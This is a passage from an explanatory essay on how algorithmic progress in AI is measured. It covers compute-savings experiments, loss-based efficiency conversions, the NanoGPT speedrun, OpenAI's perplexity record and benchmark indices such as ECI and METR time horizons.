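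Small errors in the slope also have large effects when extrapolating this far. Compute rises by a factor of about 430,000 from 3 × 10^16 to 1.3 × 10^22 operations. If the multiplier's exponent were 0.20 instead of the 0.25 in the earlier example, the extrapolated saving would be about half as large.

The slope depends on how well the experimenters trained each design. They found little earlier research on scaling LSTMs, and acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap or even change the slope. For example, switching off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. The transformer's slope has more support. Its exponent of 0.094 falls within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 from a similar study, although Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.154 with different data and a different way of splitting text.

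Other estimates offer a partial check at intermediate scales. For 2017, the team's curves imply that switching from LSTMs to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 91. Ho and colleagues' analysis of published models gave about 60, and another study gave 20 to 50 at around 10^19 operations. Both estimates are below 91 but well above the sixfold saving in the smallest runs, which supports the claim that the advantage grew with scale.

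The experiments are strongest as evidence against a constant multiplier, because the saving rose from 6.3 to 26 within the range the team tested. The factor of 725 is much less certain. A frontier-scale LSTM run would test it directly, but it would mean spending a lot of money on a design that nobody wants to use. Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless treat the experiments as conclusive evidence that past progress favoured large training runs.

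The team may also have underestimated how much the saving from mixture of experts depends on scale. They treated it as a constant twofold saving, but Forethought cites two later studies with higher estimates, one of sevenfold at 10^22 operations and the other of twentyfold at 10^20. The two estimates are inconsistent in size, but in both studies the saving grows with compute.

There is much less evidence on post-training. A model learns from reinforcement on problems with checkable answers only if it sometimes solves them, and small models level off at far lower performance than large ones. Forethought takes this as a sign that this kind of training works better at scale. Nobody has published a compute-savings curve for such training comparable to the one for LSTMs and transformers.

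### What happens if compute stops growing?

Self-sustaining acceleration is defined with physical compute held fixed, so it matters whether better methods would still raise capability under that condition. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple formulas, in which T is again training compute:

capability = A × T

capability = min(A, T) × T

In the second formula, min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Suppose compute (T) stays at 100 units while research raises A from 10 to 100 and then to 1,000. Under the first formula, capability rises from 1,000 to 10,000 and then to 100,000. Under the second, it rises from 1,000 to its ceiling of T², or 10,000, and stops there because the lab doesn't have enough compute to take advantage of further improvements.

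Under the second formula, capability can rise again only if compute does. With A at 1,000, doubling T from 100 to 200 raises capability from 10,000 to 40,000. An analyst who assumed the first formula would calculate A by dividing capability by compute, getting 100 before the increase and 200 after. The analyst would conclude that algorithmic efficiency had doubled, although researchers had discovered nothing.

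In the first formula, doubling A has the same effect as doubling T, so a scaling study that measures how capability responds to compute also measures how it responds to algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this in their main calculation, but they warn that if algorithmic progress depends on scale, the two responses can differ and scaling studies measure only the response to compute.

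They offer the second formula as an extreme case, and the retraining experiments suggest a less severe one, in which progress at fixed compute slows but doesn't stop. Using the experiments' original figures, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025, when compute was growing, with a 155-fold gain over the same period at a constant 10^18 operations. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months with growing compute and about every 13 months with constant compute.

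Even the 13-month figure may be too optimistic as a guide to steady progress, because most of the 155-fold gain comes from the move from LSTMs to transformers. The scale-independent innovations together cut compute needs by a factor of only 2.6, less than one and a half doublings of efficiency in eight years. Anyone who forecasts from the 13-month rate is therefore assuming that researchers will keep finding changes as important as the transformer.

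Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to expect faster progress than this. Researchers may have developed methods for large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that needed far more compute than they would ever have, and they couldn't have tested such methods. If compute stopped growing, the same incentives would favour methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic labs already try to do. Economists use the term "directed technical change" for this shift of research effort towards the problems that offer the greatest reward. On this view, AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips could still improve quickly.

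The argument is plausible, but it cannot be tested against the historical record, because leading labs have not had to work for long with fixed compute. Small runs also make some discoveries harder. At 10^15 operations the transformer's advantage is about sixfold, but other methods' advantages at that scale might be too small to notice or even negative. Forethought adds that researchers usually compare a rough new method with a carefully tuned old one. A large run can make the new method's advantage obvious even if it is badly implemented.

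Forethought also considers how the answer might depend on when compute stops growing. Larger runs may allow groups of methods that nobody can use today, so researchers might have many more improvements to find if compute stopped growing at 10^32 operations per run than if it stopped at 10^27. Past rates of improvement would then be a poor guide to future rates, which could be higher or lower.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

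The reference models researchers need also depend on the kind of progress they are measuring. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Researchers can observe it directly by comparing models with similar scores. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models, for a given amount of compute. To measure it, researchers need to know how well older methods would perform with today's compute. Usually nobody has trained a model that way, so they have to extrapolate, as Gundlach's team did.

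*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives one of the highest published estimates of catch-up. For each of a series of score thresholds on an index that averages ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the threshold with less training compute than any earlier model. A weighted average of the slopes implies that the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of about 57 a year, which the paper rounds to 60. The median slope implies a factor of 16.

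Two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba show how fast catch-up can be. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used roughly a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. If the compute needed for a given score fell 60-fold a year, a tenfold reduction would take about the same time.

One objection is that a few compute-heavy models drive the result. Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 are widely thought to have been trained with a great deal of compute to make up for less efficient methods. Later models could then match them with much less compute, using methods no better than those other leading labs already had. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and reached the same score band with much less compute, by available estimates, though nobody had discovered a correspondingly large improvement in that week.

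When the author removed Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, however, the weighted average fell only from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so these two models don't explain most of the result. The spread between thresholds is a more serious problem. Individual slopes imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of anywhere from about 2 to 30,000 a year. The author's overall judgement is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

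Catch-up might also be faster than frontier progress because, once a capable model exists, developers can distil smaller ones from it and competitors know that the capability is achievable. The later models in the sample also include reasoning models, whose extra inference compute the calculation doesn't count. Scale dependence would have the opposite effect, because developers who are catching up test new methods in smaller runs than those at the frontier do. A catch-up rate of 16 or 60 times a year is therefore a poor estimate of how quickly a leading lab could advance with fixed compute.

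### The two doubling times for ImageNet

Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time is also a catch-up rate, because every later classifier only had to match AlexNet's accuracy. Erdil and Besiroglu's fit across many levels of accuracy gave a doubling time of 9 months. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, expresses the faster rate as 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

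Scale dependence could explain the difference. Holding performance at AlexNet's level excludes methods that help only in larger runs, while a fit across many classifiers can include them. If scale dependence explained the whole difference, progress at a fixed scale would be 9/16, or 56%, as fast as the overall rate, and an estimate of r for a lab with fixed hardware would also fall to 56% of its value.

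But when Erdil and Besiroglu held accuracy fixed at an easy level of 60%, their halving time was 7.7 months, well below 16. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the faster rate is 0.244 to 0.775 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling time of about 5 to 15 months, and Erdil and Besiroglu's 95% interval extends to 25 months. Differences in method and statistical error could therefore explain much of the gap, so it is a weak basis for a correction of 9/16.

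The ImageNet results are better evidence that research can produce large savings in small runs. The 44-fold gain at AlexNet's accuracy came from models that used less and less compute, which the extreme formula with a ceiling at T² would not predict. Image classifiers may differ from language models here, but the results are some evidence that researchers could find useful methods without ever-larger training runs.

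## What do loss at fixed compute and training time to a fixed loss measure?

The ImageNet studies held accuracy fixed and let compute vary. A researcher can instead train models using an old and a new method with the same compute and compare their losses. This comparison is direct, but its result is in units of prediction error, and the Jones law requires a quantity that can keep doubling. A scaling law converts the difference in loss into such a quantity.

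In language modelling, loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token in a test text, given the tokens before it. It is also called log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate", where the loss on the last word depends on the probability the model assigned to "chocolate" after the first three words. The model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 4% at a loss of 3.28 and about 47% at a loss of 0.76.

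### From a fall in loss to a gain in efficiency

The scaling law in terms of effective compute is

L = E + a(A·C)^(−α)

C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A·C is effective compute. E is the irreducible loss, written L₀ in Ho and colleagues' equation. The constant a sets the scale of the reducible loss, L − E, and α determines how quickly it falls as effective compute grows. With α = 0.10, each doubling of effective compute cuts the reducible loss by about 7%.

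If both methods use the same C, dividing one reducible loss by the other cancels a and C:

A_new / A_old = ((L_old − E) / (L_new − E))^(1/α)

Suppose a new method lowers the loss from 2.10 to 2.05 at the same compute, with a loss floor of 1.70 and an α of 0.10, close to the exponent that Gundlach's team measured for transformers. The reducible loss falls from 0.40 to 0.35, a ratio of 1.143. Raising this ratio to the power 1/0.10, or 10, gives an efficiency gain of 3.8, so a 2.4% fall in total loss corresponds to an almost fourfold saving in compute.

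The tenth power also magnifies errors. If α were 0.15, close to Hoffmann and colleagues' figure, the gain would be 2.4 instead of 3.8. An error in α multiplies the estimated growth rate of A by the same factor at every date, so it changes the level of r but cannot make steady progress look like acceleration.

An error in the floor, E, is worse because its effect grows as the loss approaches E. The table shows the efficiency gain implied by two 0.05 drops in loss, with α fixed at 0.10.

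| Assumed floor E | Loss falls from 2.10 to 2.05 | Loss falls from 1.90 to 1.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 2.9× | 6.2× |
| 1.70 | 3.8× | 18× |
| 1.80 | 6.2× | 1,024× |

If the floor is uncertain by 0.1 in either direction, the highest estimate of the first gain is about twice the lowest, and the highest estimate of the second is 165 times the lowest.

A wrong estimate of the loss floor can also create a false trend. Suppose the true floor is 1.60, the loss starts at 2.10, and efficiency doubles every year. An analyst who sets the floor at 1.80 would calculate a 3.3-fold gain in the first year and a 4.1-fold gain in the fourth. The growth rate of A would appear to rise even though it was constant, and a fitted β would be too low.

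Researchers estimate E and α together from the same training runs, so errors in the two partly offset each other. If an analyst leaves out the floor, as Ho and colleagues did, the fitted exponent comes out smaller to compensate. In the worked example, a curve with no floor but the right slope at a loss of 2.10 would give a gain of 3.5, close to the correct 3.8. For the fall from 1.90 to 1.85, the same curve would give 4.1 instead of 18. The conversion is therefore fairly safe within the range of losses that the scaling runs covered, but not beyond it. It also assumes that better methods leave α unchanged, and the move from LSTMs to transformers changed it.

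### Fixed loss on fixed hardware

If we fix the loss instead of the compute, we don't need E or α, because A is then the inverse of the compute used, whatever the shape of the curve.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time. Participants train the model on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, until its loss on a held-out sample reaches 3.28. Every official run uses eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the fastest run holds the record. Participants may change the network's design, the rule for adjusting its parameters, the training schedule and the code that runs on the chips. Because training times vary a little from run to run, a new record needs several runs to confirm it.

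When the contest began in May 2024, training took about 45 minutes. By April 2026, 82 records had brought the time below 2 minutes. METR puts the speedup at 33-fold, or about five doublings in two years. Cunningham and colleagues' 700-fold figure starts in 2019, so it also includes progress from before the contest.

The contest measures time, which depends on more than the number of operations:

training time = operations needed / operations the chips complete per second

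A better rule for adjusting parameters can reduce the number of operations needed to reach the fixed loss by letting the model learn from less text. Systems engineering increases the number of operations completed per second, for example through a faster data loader, the code that feeds text to the chips, which keeps them from waiting between steps. If one change cuts the operations needed by 20% and another lets the chips complete 25% more operations per second, training time falls by 36%, but a study that counted operations would record only the first change.

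Both changes are useful to a lab with a fixed stock of chips. But the gains from systems engineering are limited, because chips can't exceed their peak speed. A team that raises its chips from 30% to 60% of peak halves its training time, but can't halve it again the same way. If much of the recent speedup came from such gains, extrapolating from past records would overstate how long the progress can continue.

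The speedrun also excludes most gains from better data, since everyone trains on FineWeb. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two. With 10^19 operations, newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7, so the speedrun leaves out the larger source of savings at that scale. They warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from worse text, and that many design changes made larger runs possible rather than reducing the compute that small ones need.

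### The human cost of a 1% improvement

Few records of AI progress include a measure of the effort behind them. In July 2026 METR estimated this effort for the speedrun from two sources. It interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which together improved the training time by 9.8%. The contributors remembered spending around 140 hours on these six records, or about 14 hours per 1% improvement.

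METR also had a language model read the code changes, discussions and logs for every record and estimate the hours behind each. The estimates came to about 10 hours per 1% improvement. On the six records that the contributors had described, the model's total was 37% too low, so METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours. At $150 an hour this is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. Halving the training time requires about 69 successive improvements of 1%, which would take around 1,100 hours of work at this rate.

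These figures leave out compute because each of the two contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck. METR also didn't count the hours outside researchers spent on the published papers that three of the six records drew on.

The cost per 1% seemed to stay about the same while the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. METR interprets this with a version of the Jones law in which λ and δ are both 1:

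(dA/dt)/A = R A^(−β)

Rearranging shows that the effort needed for a 1% gain in A is proportional to A^β, so it should rise by a factor of 2^β when A doubles. If it doesn't rise at all, β is zero. With λ = 1, the return to research, r, is 1/β, so a β near zero would imply a very large r.

METR doubts that β would stay near zero over a wider range, and expects improvements to become harder to find as efficiency rises. The contributors said that their tools and intuition had improved with practice while the remaining ideas became scarcer, and that these two effects had roughly cancelled out. The effects won't necessarily keep cancelling out.

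A single doubling is also too short a range to distinguish a β of zero from other plausible values. If β were 0.2, Jones's figure for computer chips, the effort per 1% would have risen by only 15%. A rise of 50% would mean a β of about 0.6 and an r of about 1.7. The effort estimates are too rough to rule out either increase. Contributors spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and failures leave little trace in the submitted code. If later records took more failed attempts, the language model could easily have missed the increase. AI coding tools may also have reduced the human hours per record even as the problem became harder.

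Before the nineteenth record, a 1% improvement cost about $200, less than a tenth of the later price. Fitting one curve to the whole history would therefore produce a β well above zero. But many of the early records adapted techniques that researchers had already developed elsewhere, so the price was low mostly because METR did not count that earlier effort. The later records are more original and provide a fairer estimate, although they cover a much smaller range of A.

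Whether the result applies to frontier labs depends on how well small-scale improvements transfer. Muon, a parameter-update rule that speedrun participants developed, did transfer, and other developers have since widely adopted it. However, frontier labs spend a substantial share of their research budgets on experimental compute, which hardly mattered in the speedrun.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI released a record of its own models' losses, which leading labs had rarely shared. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents the record to support a proposal that developers use log-perplexity as a shared measure when they set limits on AI development. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, each tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase after pretraining. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI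 publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, for METR, 2026) fitted two joined straight lines to these losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work, gives a range of four to ten.

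The chart plots loss against release date, and the models differ in size, so it doesn't show loss at fixed compute. GPT-4.5, for instance, was larger than the models around it. Raschka asked for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Until OpenAI publishes its compute figures, nobody outside the company can calculate how much of the fall in loss came from better methods.

The scaling law shows what the calculation would involve. When both A and C change, the rate at which the loss falls is

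−dL/dt = α × (L − E) × (g_A + g_C)

where g_A and g_C are the growth rates of efficiency and compute. At a given loss, a fall 7.1 times as fast requires effective compute to grow at 7.1 times the rate. With constant growth, the fall should gradually slow down as L approaches E, so the recent speed-up runs against the normal shape of the curve.

Converting the slopes into yearly multipliers again requires assuming a floor, and Pachocki lists the unknown floor as a drawback of the measure. The next table uses a loss of 0.85, roughly what the slow trend would have reached by early 2026, starting from GPT-4's score. The floors and the α of 0.10 are illustrative.

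| Assumed floor E | Growth in effective compute before February 2026 | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5× a year | 17× a year |
| 0.5 | 1.9× a year | 86× a year |
| 0.6 | 2.4× a year | 510× a year |

An analyst would still have to divide these multipliers by the growth in training compute to find algorithmic progress. If compute grew tenfold per year after February, the middle row would imply an 8.6-fold gain in efficiency. If it grew threefold, the gain would be 29-fold.

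The slow period is almost as puzzling as the fast one. Ho and colleagues estimated that better pretraining methods alone raise effective compute 2.7-fold a year, but all three multipliers before 2026 are lower than that, even though they include growth in physical compute. A smaller α would raise them. OpenAI may also have fallen behind the general trend in pretraining and then caught up.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues for this explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, gw writes, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a new base model of around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary research and then increased compute in several steps. gw offers this as the hypothesis to beat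 and does not claim that it is certainly right.

If gw is right, an analyst who compared the 2026 fall in loss only with the 2026 research effort would greatly overestimate the return to research, because researchers did much of the work behind that fall in earlier years. Averaging over the whole period reduces this problem. METR's two slopes imply that loss fell by an average of a little under 0.05 a year from late 2022 to late 2026. That is about twice the slope of the slow period, while the slope of the fast period is about seven times as steep as the slow one.

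Anthropic's data somewhat support this reading. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and that OpenAI's unusually flat record before then may explain part of the difference. The two companies test their models on different texts, so the curves can't show which has the better model.

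### The choice of test text

A loss value can be interpreted only if we know what text it was measured on. OpenAI's 0.76 is lower than the speedrun's 3.28 partly because OpenAI's models are much larger, but also because code is more predictable than general web text. The loss floor E also depends on the text, so an estimate made on web pages can't be assumed to hold for a codebase.

Loss per token also depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. Suppose a new tokenizer splits the same file into 10% fewer tokens, and the new model predicts the whole file exactly as well as the old one did. The same total loss is now spread over fewer tokens, so a loss of 0.90 per token becomes 1.00. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Such a change could hide real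 progress during the flat period. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small.

Training data can also affect the result. If developers add more code to the training mix, a model will get better at predicting code even if its other abilities improve less. Patel and Han were varying the training text, so they scored their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of using loss.

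The problem may be smaller than it sounds for comparisons across models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of open models on three mixtures of web text, code and miscellaneous material, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted for differences in tokenizers. Losses on the three mixtures were strongly correlated. Losses on individual collections of text were sometimes less strongly correlated, which is a reason to be careful with a measure based on one company's codebase.

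An average of logarithms is also very sensitive to a few bad predictions. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes an extreme case, a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to some tokens that occur, so its loss is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Nobody would build such a model by accident, but similar, smaller quirks could raise a model's loss without making it less useful.

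### What pretraining loss leaves out

Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining loss between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, although OpenAI's models had become far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later reasoning model. Their pretraining losses were about equal, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Under the conversion formula, making o3 from GPT-4o would count as no progress.

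Ivanov estimated how much progress among open models the measure doesn't capture. The study fitted an equation to 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's Epoch Capabilities Index from its release date and the loss of its base model. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so changes that did not affect the loss account for about 52% of that improvement, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The sample is small, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

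Loss can also start to fall faster without a matching change in capability indices. Techkoll reports that when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's capability index showed a corresponding break in trend. Researchers at METR hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at greater length. If so, benchmark scores can improve while the loss stays flat, and a lower loss need not raise them at the same speed.

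How much the loss falls gives little indication of which new abilities a model will have. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but the scaling law contains no term for any particular ability. It predicts how much better a model will be at guessing text, and the link between guessing text and proving theorems or writing software is an observed correlation.

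If an analyst uses pretraining loss as the output but counts reinforcement learning teams in research input, the estimate of r will usually be too low, because those teams' work cannot improve pretraining loss.

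## Can benchmark gains serve as a measure of research output?

Benchmark scores reflect gains from reinforcement learning that pretraining loss doesn't measure, and they come from tasks people want models to do. But most scores are percentages, which can't exceed 100%, and the Jones law needs a quantity that can keep growing.

### From accuracy to log-odds

Accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, cannot exceed 100%. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which modern models score perfectly. Researchers kept improving image recognition after that, but their output would be zero if measured by accuracy on MNIST.

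Equal gains in accuracy don't necessarily mean equal progress. Going from 50% to 51% eliminates one in fifty of a model's errors, while going from 98% to 99% eliminates half of them. The usual remedy is to convert accuracy P into log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). On this scale, the step from 50% to 51% is 0.04 and the step from 98% to 99% is 0.70, almost 18 times as large.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key limit how high a model's log-odds can go, which would otherwise have no upper limit. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that is always right scores 98%, or log-odds of about 3.9.

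Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, used this transformation to fit research production functions for two computer vision tasks. One was classifying ImageNet photographs. The other was finding objects in the pictures of MS COCO, another standard collection. They assumed that accuracy depends on the level of technology A through P = A / (1 + A), which makes A the odds of a correct answer. At 80% accuracy A is 4, and at 90% it is 9. The growth in A from an old model to a new one is then

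ln(P_new / P_old) + ln((1 − P_old) / (1 − P_new))

The left-hand term is the proportional rise in accuracy, and the right-hand term is the proportional fall in errors. When a model raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the terms are 0.06 and 0.29, so most of the measured progress comes from the fall in errors.

For P_old, they used the median accuracy of the models that papers of the time used as baselines. Their output variable is a new model's gain in log-odds over that median baseline. They related this gain to the compute used for the new model and the human capital of its authors. To estimate human capital, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning publications to compress the authors' track records into a single number and predict citations and journal quality from it.

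A study of 96 image classifiers and 40 object detectors found that 1% more compute was associated with a 0.11% to 0.25% larger benchmark gain, and 1% more human capital with a 0.25% to 0.35% larger gain. If compute and scientists are moderately substitutable, as the study's data suggest, a lab that spends efficiently would put 29% to 44% of its budget into compute. In most fields of American science and engineering, capital equipment takes less than 20% of the budget.

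These elasticities describe how progress responds to effort, as λ does in the Jones law. They don't give a return to research, which also requires an estimate of idea difficulty, β. Besiroglu and colleagues couldn't estimate β because they compared models from the same year and used a separate constant for each year, which absorbed the existing level of technology.

The study's output variable also combines gains from better methods with gains from larger training runs. Training the baseline design with ten times the compute will usually raise its accuracy, and the formula counts this as growth in A. A compute-savings measure would show no progress in this case. The study's A is therefore closer to model capability than to algorithmic efficiency.

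### Adding new benchmarks to an index

Any single benchmark is useful only while models' scores are neither near zero nor near the maximum. Douglas and Verstyuk address this with an index of 8,858 task-dataset combinations. The index rises when a model sets a new record on one of them or when researchers introduce a new one, so it can keep growing after scores on old benchmarks reach their ceilings.

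The benchmark index doubles about every 2.5 to 3 years, while AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten years over a much longer record. Part of this gap comes from the difference in periods, because patents have grown about as fast as the benchmark measures since 2012. One weakness of the index as an output variable is that publishing a new test raises it, even if nobody has found a better way to build a model.

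The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by estimating how hard each benchmark is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind it. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If s is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73% and a model one unit below it scores 27%.

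Overlapping benchmarks make it possible to compare models that never took the same test. If model X scores 27% on one benchmark and model Y scores 50%, Y is one unit above X. If Y then scores 27% on a harder benchmark that X never took, and model Z scores 73%, Z is two units above Y and three above X. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a table of scores with many gaps. Todd puts the number of benchmarks at 37 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*.

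The zero and the unit of this scale are conventions. The formula uses only the difference C − D, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predicted scores. Neither does multiplying every capability and difficulty by ten and dividing every slope by ten. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. Because the zero is a convention, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Anthropic publishes its own version of the index, and according to Todd it gave the 130 to a later release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so scores on the two scales aren't directly comparable.

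### How many points does compute buy?

Cunningham and colleagues use a slope from Epoch AI's work of about 6.5 ECI points for each e-fold (about 2.7-fold) increase in training compute. Doubling compute therefore adds about 4.5 points, and a tenfold increase adds about 15. The 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 corresponds to a roughly 22-fold increase in effective compute.

If capability is defined as e raised to the power of the ECI, the slope of 6.5 is also the elasticity of capability with respect to compute. This is much larger than the 0.11 to 0.25 for computer vision, but its size is a result of the ECI's scale. If Epoch AI had set its two reference models 2 points apart instead of 20, the slope would be 0.65.

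The slope makes it possible to divide an index gain between compute and software. If better methods act like extra compute, then

yearly gain in ECI = 6.5 × (g_A + g_C)

where g_A and g_C are the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, in natural logarithms. Suppose a lab's best score rises by 13 points in a year. Effective compute must have grown by two log units, or 7.4-fold. If training compute grew fourfold, the remaining factor of about 1.85 is algorithmic progress, and software accounts for 31% of the gain. If training compute grew only threefold, software accounts for 45%.

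Tadepalli cites a split between software and compute on the index's original scale, which had much larger units. Software contributed 0.30 units a year and compute 0.27, so software's share was just over half.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also includes a more direct check. It groups models by training compute, keeps those that were the most capable in their group at release, and fits a line to each group with at least three such models. The median gain at fixed compute is about 0.4 units a year, but the groups range from 0.1 to 1.6. If compute still added 0.27 units a year, software's share would be anywhere from 27% to 86%. The check supports the claim that software matters but leaves its share very uncertain.

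### Hours of human work

METR's time horizon replaces the abstract unit with hours. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve for the model's chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and the model may need only minutes.

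Tadepalli describes the version of the task set that METR released in January 2026. It has 157 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning, five longer research-engineering problems and 66 software actions that take less than a minute. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it. If nobody completed it, METR's researchers estimate the length.

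On this set, the horizon of the best models doubled every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% interval of 162 to 223 days. Since 2023 it has doubled every 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161. These rates are equivalent to growth of about 3.6-fold a year for the whole period and 6.9-fold a year since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the same data, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for the most recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

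Unlike ECI points, hours have a true zero, so ratios between time horizons are meaningful, and an analyst can calculate a growth rate from them without choosing a base for an exponential. The growth rate also depends fairly little on whose completion times are used. If faster workers had done every task in half the time, every horizon would be half as long and the doubling time would be the same. The doubling time would change only if the faster workers saved proportionally more time on long tasks than on short ones.

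To find how much of this growth comes from software, Tadepalli starts with the estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows by 1.27 log units a year, which is Whitfill and colleagues' factor of 3.5. Training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year, or 1.50 log units. Software's share is then

1.27 / (1.27 + 1.50) = 0.46

The interval around 1.27 gives a share between 0.31 and 0.71. If Tadepalli uses Ho and colleagues' slower rate for pretraining instead, the share is 0.40.

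Tadepalli applies the 46% software share to the growth in time horizons since 2023, which may be too cautious. The elasticity of time horizon with respect to compute is about 0.45. At that elasticity, and with compute growing 4.5-fold a year, software's share is about 47% for the 196-day doubling time and about 65% for the 131-day doubling time. The higher figure assumes that compute grew no faster after 2023 and that the elasticity stayed the same.

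The elasticity estimate uses only 30 data points. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. They ran METR's tasks directly only on the Llama models, and less carefully than METR usually does. They also saw some levelling off among the largest models. If the true elasticity is lower at the frontier, compute explains less of the growth in horizons and software explains more.

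In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress comes from experiments, which need compute, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon. When they add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still reduces horizon growth by about 45%. A software share of 46% therefore does not mean that horizons would keep growing at 46% of the old rate if compute stopped growing.

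### Do equal steps on the scale mean equal gains?

A common objection to all these measures is that they can rank models but can't show how far apart the models are. Suppose an index is 100, 110, 120 and 130 in four successive years. Squaring each number and dividing by 100 gives 100, 121, 144 and 169. The ranking is the same, but steady gains of 10 points have become gains of 21, 23 and 25. Squaring the index can therefore create an acceleration, and other such changes can remove one, so they can change the estimate of β as well as the estimated return to research. Changing the base of an exponential, by contrast, only multiplies the estimated return by a constant.

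The spacing between models on the ECI comes from the S-shaped curve it assumes. On every benchmark, the formula treats a rise from 27% to 50% as equal to one from 50% to 73%. Other S-shaped curves can fit the benchmark scores about as well while spacing the models differently, and nobody has an independent measure of capability that could show which spacing is right.

The benchmarks also change along with the models, because researchers write new tests to separate the best models of the day. The fitted slopes are meant to correct for tests that separate models more sharply, but the correction depends on the assumption that every test follows the same curve. Todd reports that Epoch AI sees a faster trend in the ECI from early 2024, and that METR's time horizon also shows a faster trend. Around then, developers were starting to build reasoning models, and researchers were writing many new tests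 of mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning. Some of the apparent acceleration could come from the new tests.

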